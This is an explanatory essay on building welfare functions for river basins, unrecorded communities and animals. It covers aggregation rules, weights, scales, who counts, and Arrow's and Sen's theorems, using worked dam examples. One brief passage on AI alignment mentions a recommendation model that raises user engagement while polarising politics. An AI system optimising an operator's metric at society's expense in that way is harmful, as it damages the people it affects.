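# Building Welfare Functions for River Basins, Communities and Animals: Participatory Methods and the Gap Between Formula and Measured Welfare

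## What a welfare function is and what it needs as input

A welfare function is a rule that combines information about how each affected party fares into a single ranking or score of possible states of the world. Economists use welfare functions to compare public policies. They describe the state each policy would produce, score it, and look for the policy with the highest score. Boadway and Bruce (1984), in a textbook chapter on welfare economics, describe a function that assigns a number to every "social state", so that any two states can be ranked and the rankings never contradict one another. River managers, farm inspectors and designers of AI systems also use scores like these, often without calling them welfare functions.

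A welfare subject is a party whose condition enters the score and who can itself be made better or worse off. In textbooks, the subjects are usually adults who shop, vote and answer surveys, so information about them is plentiful. Information is much scarcer for communities missing from official data and for animals, and for a river basin it is unclear what the information would even describe. People have therefore tried to build the function with those affected, or with someone who speaks for them. Checking whether the resulting formulas match how the parties actually fare requires observation.

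### An example with three people

Suppose three people live along one river: a farmer who irrigates, a shopkeeper in the town, and a fisher downstream. Their government can build a large dam, build a smaller dam that releases water in the spawning season, or build nothing. Someone has scored how well each person would fare under each plan, from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Farmer | Shopkeeper | Fisher | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
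|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 80 | 1 |
| Smaller dam | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 168 | 4 |
| No dam | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Adding the scores ranks the large dam first. Comparing plans by their lowest score, which counts only whoever is worst off, ranks the option of building no dam first. Multiplying the scores ranks the smaller dam first, because one very low score greatly lowers the product. All three columns on the right are based on the same facts.

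Economists call the sum rule utilitarian and the lowest-score rule maximin. They often link maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to "primary goods" and not to utilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Maximin treats the distributions (1,2,5), (1,3,5) and (1,3,6) as equally good because the worst-off person has 1 in each. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on, so it ranks (1,3,6) best and (1,2,5) worst. Theorists have also built a continuum of rules between the sum and maximin.

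### The five choices

Before anyone can fill in such a table and read off a winner, somebody has to make five choices.

1. Who counts. Strike the fisher from the table and the large dam wins under all three rules, with a sum of 18, a product of 80 and a lowest score of 8. The quarrel about rules disappears together with the person who stood to lose.

2. Which indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for welfare, such as income or fish biomass. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, describe each person by a bundle of attributes, which might include consumption, leisure, health and the quality of the environment. Research on optimal taxation often keeps only consumption and leisure. A longer list is more accurate and harder to work with, and Adler and Decancq report that the literature has no rigorous account of how to strike that balance. If the fisher's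 score came from cash income alone, it would miss the fish that her household eats.

3. Which scales. Suppose the fisher's welfare runs from 0 to 100 while the other two stay on 0 to 10. The sum now favours no dam (60, against 53 and 28), and the lowest-score rule favours the large dam (8, against 6 and 5). Both verdicts have flipped and nobody's life has changed. Across species it is not obvious what a full score even means. Fleurbaey and Leppanen (2021), in *Toward a theory of ecosystem well being*, reject the popular idea that all organisms are equally well off when they reach their full capacity, because a species with a short natural lifespan would then count as having no disadvantage. On their view an organism with both lower capacities and lower achievements than another is worse off, and a specialised organism does better the more it cares about the things it is specialised in.

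4. Which weights. A weight says how much one party or indicator counts against another. Double the fisher's weight in the original sum and the smaller dam wins with 21, against 20 for each of the others. Leaving the weights equal is also a decision. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write the function as an average of *w*(*x*) × *u*(*x*), where *u* is the utility of person *x* and *w* is a weight that the planner chooses, and they point out that setting every *w* to 1 already takes a position on whose gains matter.

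5. Which aggregation rule. This is the formula that combines the weighted indicators: a sum, a product, the lowest score or something in between. The order of the steps matters as well. Say Ann scores 1 on both income and health while Bob scores 2 on both, and compare that with a case where Ann has 1 and 2 and Bob has 2 and 1. An analyst who totals income and health separately gets 3 and 3 either way. One who first works out how each person is doing, letting good health make up for low income, finds Ann behind Bob in the first case and level in the second. For a community that is short of water as well as money, only the second procedure registers that the same people bear both.

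A formal welfare architecture is a written statement of these choices: who counts, which indicators represent their welfare, how to scale and weight each indicator, and what rule combines them.

### Why economists left the choices to society

Early welfare economists such as Arthur Pigou were willing to compare one person's utility with another's. Their successors in the 1930s rejected such comparisons and relied on the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement only if everybody gains (or, in some versions, if some gain and nobody loses). But most policies hurt someone. In the dam example, the principle cannot rank any two plans, because the fisher loses whenever the other two gain.

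Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 instead wrote social welfare as *W*(*U*₁(*x*), …, *U*ₙ(*x*)), where *x* is a state of society and *U*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of person *i* in that state. They did not insist on any one form for *W*. Samuelson thought economists could legitimately work out what follows from a value judgement they do not hold. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reads this as making society, not the economist, responsible for specifying the function. Data alone cannot specify it, because they might show how many fish the fisher in the example will catch below a dam, but not how many points of the farmer's welfare make up for one of the fisher's. As Boadway and Bruce put it, nobody can order social states without prior value judgements, though people sometimes make them implicitly.

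Economists, however, rarely have a finished *W* to work from. Bergson and Samuelson believed that principles of fairness could turn people's preference rankings into comparable utilities, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they never specified those principles. Theorems about aggregation rule out some functions but do not identify a single correct one. In practice, Manski observes, researchers adopt "pragmatic" functions, which they justify by some mix of conjecture about what society values, studies of what people prefer, and mathematical convenience. Mathematical convenience has no moral standing, and a reader of the final score cannot easily tell how much it influenced the choice of function.

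### Where the usual evidence runs out

When economists do look for society's judgements, they mostly use purchases, votes and survey answers. Each source has faults, even for ordinary consumers. The standard method of cost-benefit analysis adds up people's willingness to pay, which tilts the result towards the rich because they can offer more.

Adler and Decancq write a person's well-being as *w*(*a*, *R*), where *a* is the bundle of attributes and *R* is the person's own ranking of such bundles. This notation helps to show what goes wrong in the harder cases. The measure they favour needs both inputs and obeys a "Deference Principle", which means it scores one bundle at least as high as another exactly when the person ranks it at least as high. They defend this on grounds of autonomy, after correcting preferences that rest on misinformation or inconsistency.

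We can measure any amount of *a* for a river basin (flow, temperature, fish counts), but it has no preferences and therefore no *R*. Philosophers also dispute whether it has a welfare at all. Fleurbaey and Leppanen write that ecosystems are usually valued solely through the services they provide to people. International assessments have at times recognised that nature also has intrinsic value, but Fleurbaey and Leppanen find that a framework for trading off the two kinds of value remains elusive.

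The members of an unrecorded community have attributes and preferences like anyone else, but nobody has recorded them. Market data contain little about people who grow or catch most of what they use, and votes and survey samples leave out people who are on no register. Fleurbaey and Leppanen add that most theories of human welfare concentrate on people with standard abilities and wide access to markets, and fit others badly. Somebody could at least collect the missing data by going there and asking. An analyst who instead uses averages from neighbouring districts is assuming that the community resembles its neighbours.

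Animals are harder to include because they cannot answer a questionnaire. A hen plausibly has an *R*, and her behaviour gives some evidence of it, but economists have mostly asked humans instead, for instance by estimating how much extra shoppers will pay for cage-free eggs. Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, object that this values animals only through human altruism, although most animals, unlike water or trees, have a nervous system and can feel pain and pleasure. The objection seems right, because if shoppers stopped caring about hens, the estimated value of a hen's welfare would fall to zero even though her welfare had not changed. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, review work on including the animals' own perspective, with practical application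 in mind.

### How a formula and a measurement can part

Measured welfare is how well a party fares according to observations made independently of the formula. It can differ from the formula's score for three reasons, all of which appear in an example from Rosenfeld and Xu. A school has money to help some students pass an exam they need to graduate. It trains a model on past participants to predict which students the help will work for, and chooses students based on those predictions.

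One reason is that nobody settled how much a pass should count for different students. The model counts it the same for a struggling student as for a comfortable one, and no one at the school need have decided this, because it came with the method. More data cannot fix this, because there is no agreed standard to check the score against. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe the general situation, in which members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no common view on B against C. A welfare function will still assign numbers to B and C.

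An indicator or score can also have low validity, meaning it does not closely track what it is meant to measure. The school's model, for example, predicts whether help will be effective but not how much a given student gains from passing. National income has the same weakness, since a rise in it reflects a rise in social welfare only under stringent assumptions, most conspicuously that incomes are already optimally distributed.

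The remaining reason is that acting on the function brings results other than those predicted. Some selected students may turn the offer down and leave places empty, and when places are scarce, applicants compete to look qualified. This can happen even if all five choices were sound. Adler and Decancq's framework has a separate "uncertainty module" for this, which ranks policies as probability distributions over outcomes. But Manski argues that until recently welfare economists mostly assumed the planner knew enough about consequences to pick the best action, when those consequences are often highly uncertain.

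Nobody can observe the fisher's welfare directly. A researcher can weigh her catch, record what her household eats or ask how satisfied she is, but each of these is also an indicator with its own faults. Both the formula and the measurement are therefore imperfect, and when they disagree, either may be wrong. Agreement between them is stronger evidence the more independent they are. For example, checking a score built on fish biomass against a measurement of fish biomass tests little more than the arithmetic.

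### Why designers of AI systems need one

Developers commonly train AI systems to maximise a numerical objective. If a system affects many people, its objective acts as a welfare function, whether or not anyone intended it to. Rosenfeld and Xu show this for a standard objective in machine learning, the share of correct predictions. Maximising it is the same as maximising a welfare function that weights everyone equally and sets each person's utility to 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is not.

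Korinek and Balwit distinguish a system that pursues its operator's goals ("direct alignment") from one that pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects ("social alignment"). Their example is a recommendation model that achieves its operator's goal of keeping users engaged but also makes politics more polarised. They recommend welfare functions as a benchmark for social alignment, but warn that imposing a bad one does harm even if well intended. Because people disagree, Korinek and Balwit would hold AI systems only to rankings that people generally agree on.

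### What makes a method participatory

In a participatory method, those affected, or people who speak for them, help choose the subjects, indicators, weights or rule. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing, gives one reason to involve them. It argues that communities should keep the capacity to decide which goals a system pursues, because support for their wellbeing otherwise risks becoming paternalism.

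Methods labelled participatory give participants very different amounts of control, so it helps to ask which of the five choices the participants actually made. A survey of how much residents value fish compared with irrigation is a form of elicitation, which means obtaining weights or judgements through structured questions or choices. The residents supply the weights, and the researchers decide the rest. Villagers who decide for themselves what marks out a poor household are choosing indicators. A legislature that appoints a guardian for a river has changed who counts, but may not have settled any of the other choices.

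The guardian is a proxy representative, a person or body that speaks for a party that cannot speak for itself, and it may misjudge that party's preferences. Korinek and Balwit remark that even a perfect altruist acting for society becomes a dictator once the preferences the altruist perceives differ from the real ones, and that the danger is greatest where no democratic process can correct the error. Because a river or a hen cannot vote out or contradict its proxy, as people can, any correction has to come from measurement or from other humans.

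Deciding who counts is probably the hardest of the five choices to share with participants, because somebody has to draw up the invitation list before the first meeting. A community missing from the data is likely to be missing from that list too.

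## Whether a river basin or a community has a welfare of its own

The dam example listed three people as welfare subjects, and a conservationist might want to add the river basin as a fourth, with its own score under each plan. That makes sense only if a plan can be good or bad *for* the basin, apart from its effects on those who live there or care about the place. Many things are valuable without having a good of their own. *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman's reply to 33 ecologists who had asserted the intrinsic value of ecosystems, gives the example of a painting. Someone who destroys it may wrong the people who value it, but does not wrong the painting.

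*Against etiological function accounts of interests* (McShane, 2019) recounts how philosophers have tried to separate things that have interests from things that don't. Breaking a rock in half does not harm the rock, because being whole was never any better for it. Running a car without oil is bad for the engine, but only because people want the car to work, so the good at stake is theirs. A plant seems different, because stepping on it damages the vessels that carry its water and sugars and so interferes with the processes that keep it alive, whatever anybody wants from it. Philosophers say the plant has a "good of its own". The dispute is over whether a river basin has one too.

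Climate change has made the question more practical. Conservationists could once restore an ecosystem to its historical state and assume that this was good for it. McShane (2014) points out in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* that what once grew in a place may no longer survive there. A manager choosing between a river's historical state and a new one that would last needs some idea of what it means for a river to do well, or has to say whose welfare the work is for.

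### Counting only those who can feel

Unlike a basin, a dog has a point of view from which its pain is bad, even if everyone else benefits from it. If welfare requires a point of view, the basin's welfare is the welfare of the people and animals living in it, and "the river is suffering" is shorthand for what is happening to them. The disappearance of a species from the river then matters only if it makes some sentient creature worse off.

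This position also has a political motive. Treating people as though only the state's interests mattered has gone along with slavery and genocide, and Jeremy Bentham, among others, denied that states or other collectives have interests at all. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, argues that environmentalists who put the whole above its parts are inconsistent, because they accept sacrificing individual animals for the whole but not humans. These environmentalists could reply that both wholes and individuals count and that humans count for more, but they would then need to justify those weights.

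Counting only inhabitants in a welfare function avoids double counting. If the fisher's score already reflects her catch, a separate basin score that rises with the fish stock partly counts the same fish again. But counting only inhabitants also makes the usual river indicators harder to interpret, because fish biomass can rise when there are more fish, even if none of them fares better.

The main objection to this view is its implication that a planet with rich, flourishing ecosystems but no conscious life would have no value, which many people find hard to accept. McShane mentions that one could avoid this implication by saying that such ecosystems are good without being good for anyone. The basin would then matter, but not as a welfare subject, and anyone who takes this position would still have to explain how to weigh its value against welfare.

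In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which is about artificial systems, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini propose a general test under which anything that can possess a welfare good can have wellbeing, with no further condition. Whether a river basin passes this test depends on what counts as a welfare good. A basin cannot have pleasure or satisfied preferences. If health or continued functioning is a welfare good, a basin may qualify, but so may a great many other things.

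### Ecosystems as more than their inhabitants

The best argument that ecosystems have a welfare begins with organisms that feel nothing. Biocentrists, who hold that all living things matter morally, argue that pleasure and pain are just tools some animals use to find what is good for them and avoid what is bad. An amoeba does the same with chemical signals. Kenneth Goodpaster, borrowing an image from Mark Lipsey, compared pleasure to the applause for a job well done. He held that welfare lies in doing the job, which an organism can do without feeling anything.

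If welfare does not require feelings, an ecosystem may have a welfare of its own. After a flood, plants recolonise the gravel bars and nutrients continue to cycle, even though the individual organisms are different. *Ecosystem health, ecosystem services, and the well-being of humans* (2022) defines a healthy ecosystem as one that is active, maintains its organisation and autonomy over time, and is resilient to stress. Other writers refer to integrity, a condition that an ecosystem tends towards unless something interferes.

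The philosopher Harley Cahen objected that this mistakes by-products for goals. Reeds on a floodplain take up nitrogen because it helps them grow, and cleaner water downstream is a side effect. Cahen thought that goals could give rise to interests but by-products could not.

To tell goals from by-products, many biocentrists have relied on a definition of function that Larry Wright published in 1973. Roughly, *F* is the function of a trait *T* if

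- *T* is there because it does *F*, and
- *F* is a consequence of *T*'s being there.

Hearts exist today because they pump blood, which helped past animals survive and reproduce. But ecosystems do not reproduce, so it is hard to see how natural selection could favour an ecosystem for having a useful trait in the same way. Without selected traits, ecosystems have no functions in Wright's sense, and hence no goals or interests. Cahen allowed that selection might act on whole communities of species, but mainstream ecological and evolutionary theory gave him little reason to expect it.

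McShane's 2014 article disputes the link between selection and interests. Biologists now distinguish several roles in evolution that they once grouped together as the "unit of selection". Replicators copy themselves, and by rough consensus only genes do that. Interactors deal directly with the environment, and can include organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems. Another role belongs to whatever comes to display adaptations over generations, and the main candidates are genes and species. The argument against ecosystems having interests needs a role that organisms fill and larger wholes do not, and none of these roles meets that requirement.

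Selection history is also a poor guide to what is good for an organism now. McShane gives the example of a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, where releasing a lot of water through its pores kept it cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores still have the same function, but performing it may kill the plant.

*How ecological collectives are morally considerable* offers another reply, concluding that supposed human individuals are themselves ecological collectives. Each of us houses thousands of species of bacteria, which help regulate metabolism and immunity. The paper grounds concern for collectives in moral sentiments, an approach it traces from David Hume through Charles Darwin to the conservationist Aldo Leopold.

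These replies seriously weaken the by-product objection, but they do not show that a basin has a welfare, as McShane acknowledges. A person is in some sense a community of cells but also has a point of view, so it does not follow that every community is like a person. Dropping selection history also brings back an older difficulty, because if present-day organisation is enough to ground interests, then machines and other artefacts seem to have interests too. This is usually called the Problem of Scope, the name Moosavi uses in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. John Basl accepts that artefacts have interests but holds that these interests have no moral importance, and a sceptic could say the same about a river's interests.

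In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault (2018) addresses a challenge derived from Wayne Sumner's criticism of objective theories of welfare. Roughly, the challenge is that a thing can be in excellent condition for its kind without this being good from its own standpoint, because it has no standpoint.

Health is also a hard standard to apply. A lake choked with algae may come close to meeting the 2022 definition, because it can be active, organised and very hard to shift out of that state. Most people would call a clear lake healthier, but they might be judging by what they want from a lake. Even *Ecosystem health, ecosystem services, and the well-being of humans* values health through the services that people receive. About 58% of the 6,131 records it surveyed in a database of ecosystem valuations had no data on ecosystem health, so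 a planner who accepted health as the basin's welfare would often have no data to enter.

### The river as an ancestor

Māori philosophy has an account of what a river is that does not depend on feeling or selection. Whakapapa, roughly "connectedness", is the network of relationships each person is born into, which includes living people and both human and non-human ancestors. For the Whanganui Iwi, a Māori tribe, the Whanganui River is an ancestor and an indivisible living whole, and since 2017 New Zealand law has treated it as a legal person. The river's standing comes from its place in the network, so nobody has to prove that it is conscious or acts intentionally.

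People who grew up beside the river have received something from it, including part of who they are, and they owe it care in return. This affects what counts as a loss. If the river is only a supply of fresh water, a pipeline from elsewhere can replace it, but if it is also an ancestor, piped water doesn't make up for its death.

Such a view changes how welfare is combined as well as whose welfare counts. The sum rule allows a large enough gain for the farmer to outweigh any loss to the river. It also gives the two separate entries, as though the people's welfare could be described without their bond with the river. A function closer to whakapapa might first rule out any plan that harms the river irreversibly and then compare the rest. Whakapapa also helps define the river's boundary, since ecologists could draw the edge of an ecosystem in many places. The Whanganui Iwi identify the river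 by its course from the mountains to the sea and by its relationships with the tribes and sub-tribes around it.

Newman argues that relational values of this kind give reasons for protection mainly to those who share them. Such values explain why a community looks after its river, but not why a power company from elsewhere is bound to. Respect for the people whose ancestor is the river would give the company a good reason to protect it, but the river would then matter only because of the people, which is not what the Whanganui Iwi believe. For them, descent from the river is a fact that does not depend on anyone's attitude. Newman places his argument within the Western analytic tradition and does not claim that this tradition has universal authority, so the disagreement is partly about which standards of proof apply.

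### Whether a community is more than its members

The people in a fishing village clearly have a welfare, but it is less clear whether the village also has a welfare of its own, which might include keeping its language or its land.

Much of what looks like a separate communal good is already counted in the members' scores. Suppose ten families share a stretch of riverbank. Each can gain 3 points by selling its plot, but every sale takes 1 point from each of the ten families, including the seller. Selling therefore leaves any single family 2 points better off. If they all sell, each gains 3 and loses 10, and the total falls by 70. The sum of the families' scores includes this loss without a separate score for the community.

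A dying language is a better test of whether a community has a welfare of its own. Young speakers might switch one by one to the national language, find better work and never regret it, until nobody is left who minds the loss. Every member's score would have risen. If only members count, nothing bad would have happened, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain whom the loss was bad for.

*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* deals with a similar puzzle about animals. Benefiting a species could mean helping it to survive and function as a species, or raising the total welfare of its members. The paper defends a view between these, that group well-being is what benefits individuals collectively, as members of the species. It includes their welfare insofar as this depends on the group's structure, such as its social organisation, and the structure insofar as it supports their welfare.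 This view seems to apply well to human communities. One person cannot hold a conversation, so a language is a good that its speakers can only have together. But if nobody misses a lost language, this view gives less reason to mourn it than the view that continuity matters for its own sake.

Some evaluators have given groups their own terms in the formula. *Well-being policy evaluation methodology based on WE pluralism* (2023) uses one term for a smaller group, the "narrow WE", and another for a larger group, the "wide WE". A policy that both groups value adds to the well-being of both. The overall score depends on the weights. If closing a fishery is worth 4 to the village and −1 to the region, weights of 1 each give a score of 3, while raising the region's weight to 5 gives −1. Adding a term for each villager as well would count at least some of their welfare more than once.

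Giving the community a separate entry in the welfare function can also work against the people in it. If the community's continuity carries enough weight, the function could recommend keeping young people in the village when they would rather leave, which is the kind of result Bentham feared. The young people can object to this, but a river cannot object to what we claim is good for it. As McShane says of nonconscious things generally, we need some reason to believe we are not projecting our own interests onto it.

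### An attempt to compare all the organisms in a basin

Fleurbaey and Leppanen ask whether economists could extend the methods they use for people to many species at once, and eventually assess the collective well-being of an ecosystem. Their work starts with comparisons between organisms, so it does not require the basin itself to be a subject. They argue that comparing a person with a fish is the same kind of task as comparing two people, who also differ in needs, abilities and preferences, though these differences make it harder.

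They consider objective methods, based on what an organism has or can do, and subjective methods, based on what it feels or prefers. According to Dusel and Wieck's review, they criticise counting only feelings as "partly anthropocentric". Mental states matter a great deal to humans and may matter less to other species, so this method implicitly gives humans priority.

A list of objective goods is more flexible, because mobility can count for more in a swallow than in a mussel. But somebody has to weight the items. Fleurbaey and Leppanen suggest drawing on each species' own preferences, so that the weight on moving about or on company would depend on how much the species cares about each. The philosopher Heather Browning finds preferences a less convincing basis for animals than for people, since animals may want things that harm them and we cannot easily say what they would want if fully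 rational. Fleurbaey and Leppanen accept that harmful preferences exist and think a method could correct for them, though nobody has yet worked one out.

An apparently fairer approach is to score each organism by how close it comes to the best its species can attain:

normalised welfare = (actual level − species minimum) / (species maximum − species minimum)

Fleurbaey and Leppanen reject this idea, which they call the "maximum principle". A mouse that lives out its natural span of two years and a person who lives out eighty both score 1 on lifespan. The formula can also hide harm that people have caused. Dusel and Wieck give the example of dairy cows. If analysts take the minimum and maximum from today's high-yielding breeds, the cows' welfare looks less worrying and the need for sturdier breeds looks less urgent.

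Normalising has some merit, however. Tatjana Visak argues that having one's preferences satisfied means the same thing in every species, whatever the preferences are for. A mouse that has everything it wants is not missing the other 78 years of a human lifespan. Fleurbaey and Leppanen's principle about specialised organisms is partly in line with this view, since it allows very different creatures to count as fairly well off. Their principle about lower capacities and achievements ranks only the easy cases. A dog has a far better sense of smell than a human but reasons less well, so the principle cannot rank the two until someone decides how much weight to give each ability.

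Fleurbaey and Leppanen's framework needs much more work before anyone could use it to score a basin. According to Dusel and Wieck's comparison of studies in the field, it specifies no indicators and does not address how to aggregate across individuals or handle changes in population size. It also has no numerical example. If reeds and mussels have no preferences, weights drawn from preferences will not help score them.

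### Theorems that begin with a list

Welfare economics has mostly taken the list of subjects as given. The standard set-up that *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) reviews starts with a set of individuals, *N* = {1, …, *n*}, and the rule that combines their welfare can't be used to decide whether *N* should include another member.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) makes the list of who counts an explicit part of a formal model of economies containing AI agents. A "welfare-status assignment", σ, labels each non-human entity as a tool, a delegate acting for someone else, an agent, or a welfare subject. The set of those who count, *B*(σ), contains all humans and every entity that σ labels an agent or a welfare subject, so it excludes even an economically powerful AI system if σ labels it a tool or a delegate.

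Perrier uses this to restate the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics. According to the theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches a state where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In Perrier's version, "nobody" means nobody in *B*(σ), and one condition is that σ must be "fixed or procedurally determined before exchange".

Someone must settle who belongs to *B*(σ) before the proof can start, because the proof adds up costs across its members. Suppose some feasible alternative were better for one member and no worse for the rest. Everyone in the set has already chosen the best bundle they can afford, so the improved bundle must cost more at market prices, and the others must cost at least as much as before. The alternative therefore costs more in total than the market outcome. But under another condition, no feasible alternative can cost more in total,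 so such an alternative cannot exist.

Changing σ can change whether an arrangement is efficient. Suppose two ways of running a service leave every human equally well off, but one is worse for an AI system. Both can be efficient if the system counts as a tool, but if it counts as a welfare subject, the worse one is inefficient because switching would help the system and hurt no one. Perrier leaves to future work how a model might determine σ from within. Whether a basin counts as a welfare subject also has to be decided outside the theorem, for instance by a legislature or an agreement between peoples.

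### Deciding while the answer is in dispute

Suppose someone does score the basin under each of the three dam plans, again from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Sum for the three people | Basin's score | Sum with the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Smaller dam | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| No dam | 15 | 9 | 24 |

The large dam has the highest total if the basin's score is left out, but building no dam does if it is included. A government unsure whether the basin has a welfare might multiply the basin's score by the probability *p* that it does. The totals become 19 + *p* for the large dam, 17 + 6*p* for the smaller dam and 15 + 9*p* for no dam. The large dam then scores highest if *p* is below 40%, the smaller dam between 40% and about 67%, and no dam above that. The government would only need to estimate which of these ranges *p* falls in.

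The thresholds depend on the basin's scale. If its welfare runs from 0 to 100, with scores of 10, 60 and 90, the thresholds drop to 4% and about 7%. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that a basin has a welfare would still have to cancel the dam, because so much would be at stake if it did. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. There is also no agreed way to estimate *p*. Bentham and a Whanganui elder would give very different figures, and more data about the river would probably not make them agree.

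Saying that both people and ecosystems matter does not settle conflicts between them either. Newman imagines a rainforest reserve where managers ban hunting and clearing for the ecosystem's sake, although an Indigenous community has depended on the forest for generations. If the forest and the community each have a value that does not reduce to the other's, managers who recognise both still need a way to weigh them to decide which should yield. Newman thinks conservationists can defend their goals without basing them on intrinsic value. That is probably right for many rivers, because people and animals have enough at stake to justify protecting them.

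Where the lists do lead to different plans, the least misleading approach is to calculate the result with and without the disputed entry and publish both. Analysts also need to say whose welfare an indicator represents. Suppose fish numbers recover below a dam because a fishing ground was closed, and the household of the woman who fished there now eats worse than before. The fish count fails as an indicator of her welfare, but it may be accurate as an indicator of the basin's, in which case the two results together show a conflict between the basin's welfare and hers.

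## Why axioms do not fix the scales and weights

Once a government has decided whose welfare to count, it still has to make value judgements about how to combine the entries. Since the 1950s, economists have proved many theorems about which rules satisfy a few conditions that every sensible rule should meet (axioms), but nobody can derive from these theorems how many points a tonne of fish is worth.

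### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied how to turn several people's rankings of some options into one joint ranking. He used only the order in which each person puts the options, and no information about how strongly anyone feels. His conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them, are roughly these:

- The rule works whatever the individual rankings turn out to be.
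- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the joint ranking agrees.
- The joint ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five of his conditions once there are three or more options. He called the conditions "value judgments" and did not regard them as self-evident.

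The theorem applies to indicators as well as to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it also applies to a single decision maker who ranks options by several criteria. *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* (Welsch 2005) illustrates the problem with made-up figures for three pollutants on three dates.

| Date | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
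|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an inspector measures three pollutants and reports that the water has become dirtier whenever most of them have risen. Two rise between the first date and the second, and two rise between the second and the third, so the inspector reports a deterioration both times. But two of the three are lower on the third date than on the first, so comparing those dates directly shows an improvement.

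Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives points for each place in a ranking. It avoids circles if it handles all the options together, but it breaks the fourth condition. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter, who already preferred A to B, then moves B from second place to last. B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If indicators take the place of voters, the ranking of two river plans can depend on how a third plan scores, even one that nobody intends to build.

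### What Sen added

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include numerical welfare scores. He showed that Arrow's result still holds if each party has its own numerical scale but the scales cannot be compared. If some comparison between parties is possible, there are rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions.

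Different rules need different comparisons, as the dam example shows. The farmer, the shopkeeper and the fisher score 10, 8 and 1 under the large dam, 7, 6 and 4 under the smaller dam, and 5 each with no dam. Suppose the zero on the fisher's scale was in the wrong place, and she is really 6 points better off under every plan. Each plan's total rises by 6, so the large dam still has the highest total. But the lowest-score rule, which ranked no dam first, now ranks the large dam first, because the lowest score is 7 under the large dam, 6 under the smaller dam and 5 with no dam.

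If we restore the fisher's original scores and then take the square root of everybody's scores, the order of the numbers stays the same, but the gaps between high scores shrink more than the gaps between low ones. The ranking by lowest score cannot change because it depends only on that order. The smaller dam now has the highest sum, at 7.10, against 6.99 for the large dam and 6.71 for no dam. A planner must be able to compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss to use the sum, and to tell who is worse off to use the lowest score. A third kind of rule counts how many people fall below zero, as simple poverty measures do, and requires only a meaningful zero for each person.

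Whether anyone can make these comparisons depends on what welfare is. If it consists of feelings, comparisons are hard to justify even between two people, because each has access only to their own feelings. If it consists of satisfied desires, a planner could set everyone's most preferred outcome at 1 and least preferred at 0. But then a person content with cheap food counts as no better off than one who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it. Many people would consider this unfair to the first person when resources are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes comparing people by their resources, or by what they can do, as less morally problematic.

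This last approach would suit a community missing from the data once someone had collected the figures, since its members need food, health and housing like everyone else. A hen's choices may show how much more she wants one thing than another, but they do not place her gains on the same scale as the fisher's. For a river basin, we can measure only its physical condition, in kilograms, metres and degrees.

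### Indices that survive a change of units

Unlike welfare scores, many physical measurements have a true zero. If a river has no fish, the weight of its fish is zero in both kilograms and tonnes. But the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if switching to another permissible scale cannot change whether it is true. "Twice as heavy" passes this test, but "twice as hot" fails because 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, while the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44.

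Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, applied this test to whole indices by asking which formulas rank environmental conditions the same way whatever units the analyst picks. Suppose basin A has a fish biomass of 2 and a water clarity of 3, while basin B has a biomass of 4 and a clarity of 0.8.

| Formula | Basin A | Basin B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 | A |
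| Sum, with fish in a unit ten times smaller | 20 + 3 = 23 | 40 + 0.8 = 40.8 | B |
| Equal-weight product | 2^0.5 × 3^0.5 ≈ 2.45 | 4^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 ≈ 1.79 | A |
| Equal-weight product, with fish in a unit ten times smaller | 20^0.5 × 3^0.5 ≈ 7.75 | 40^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 ≈ 5.66 | A |

With the sum, the ranking depends on the choice of unit, and a unit just a tenth smaller is enough to put B ahead. With the product, a change of unit multiplies both basins' results by the same number (about 3.16 for a factor of ten), so A stays ahead in any units.

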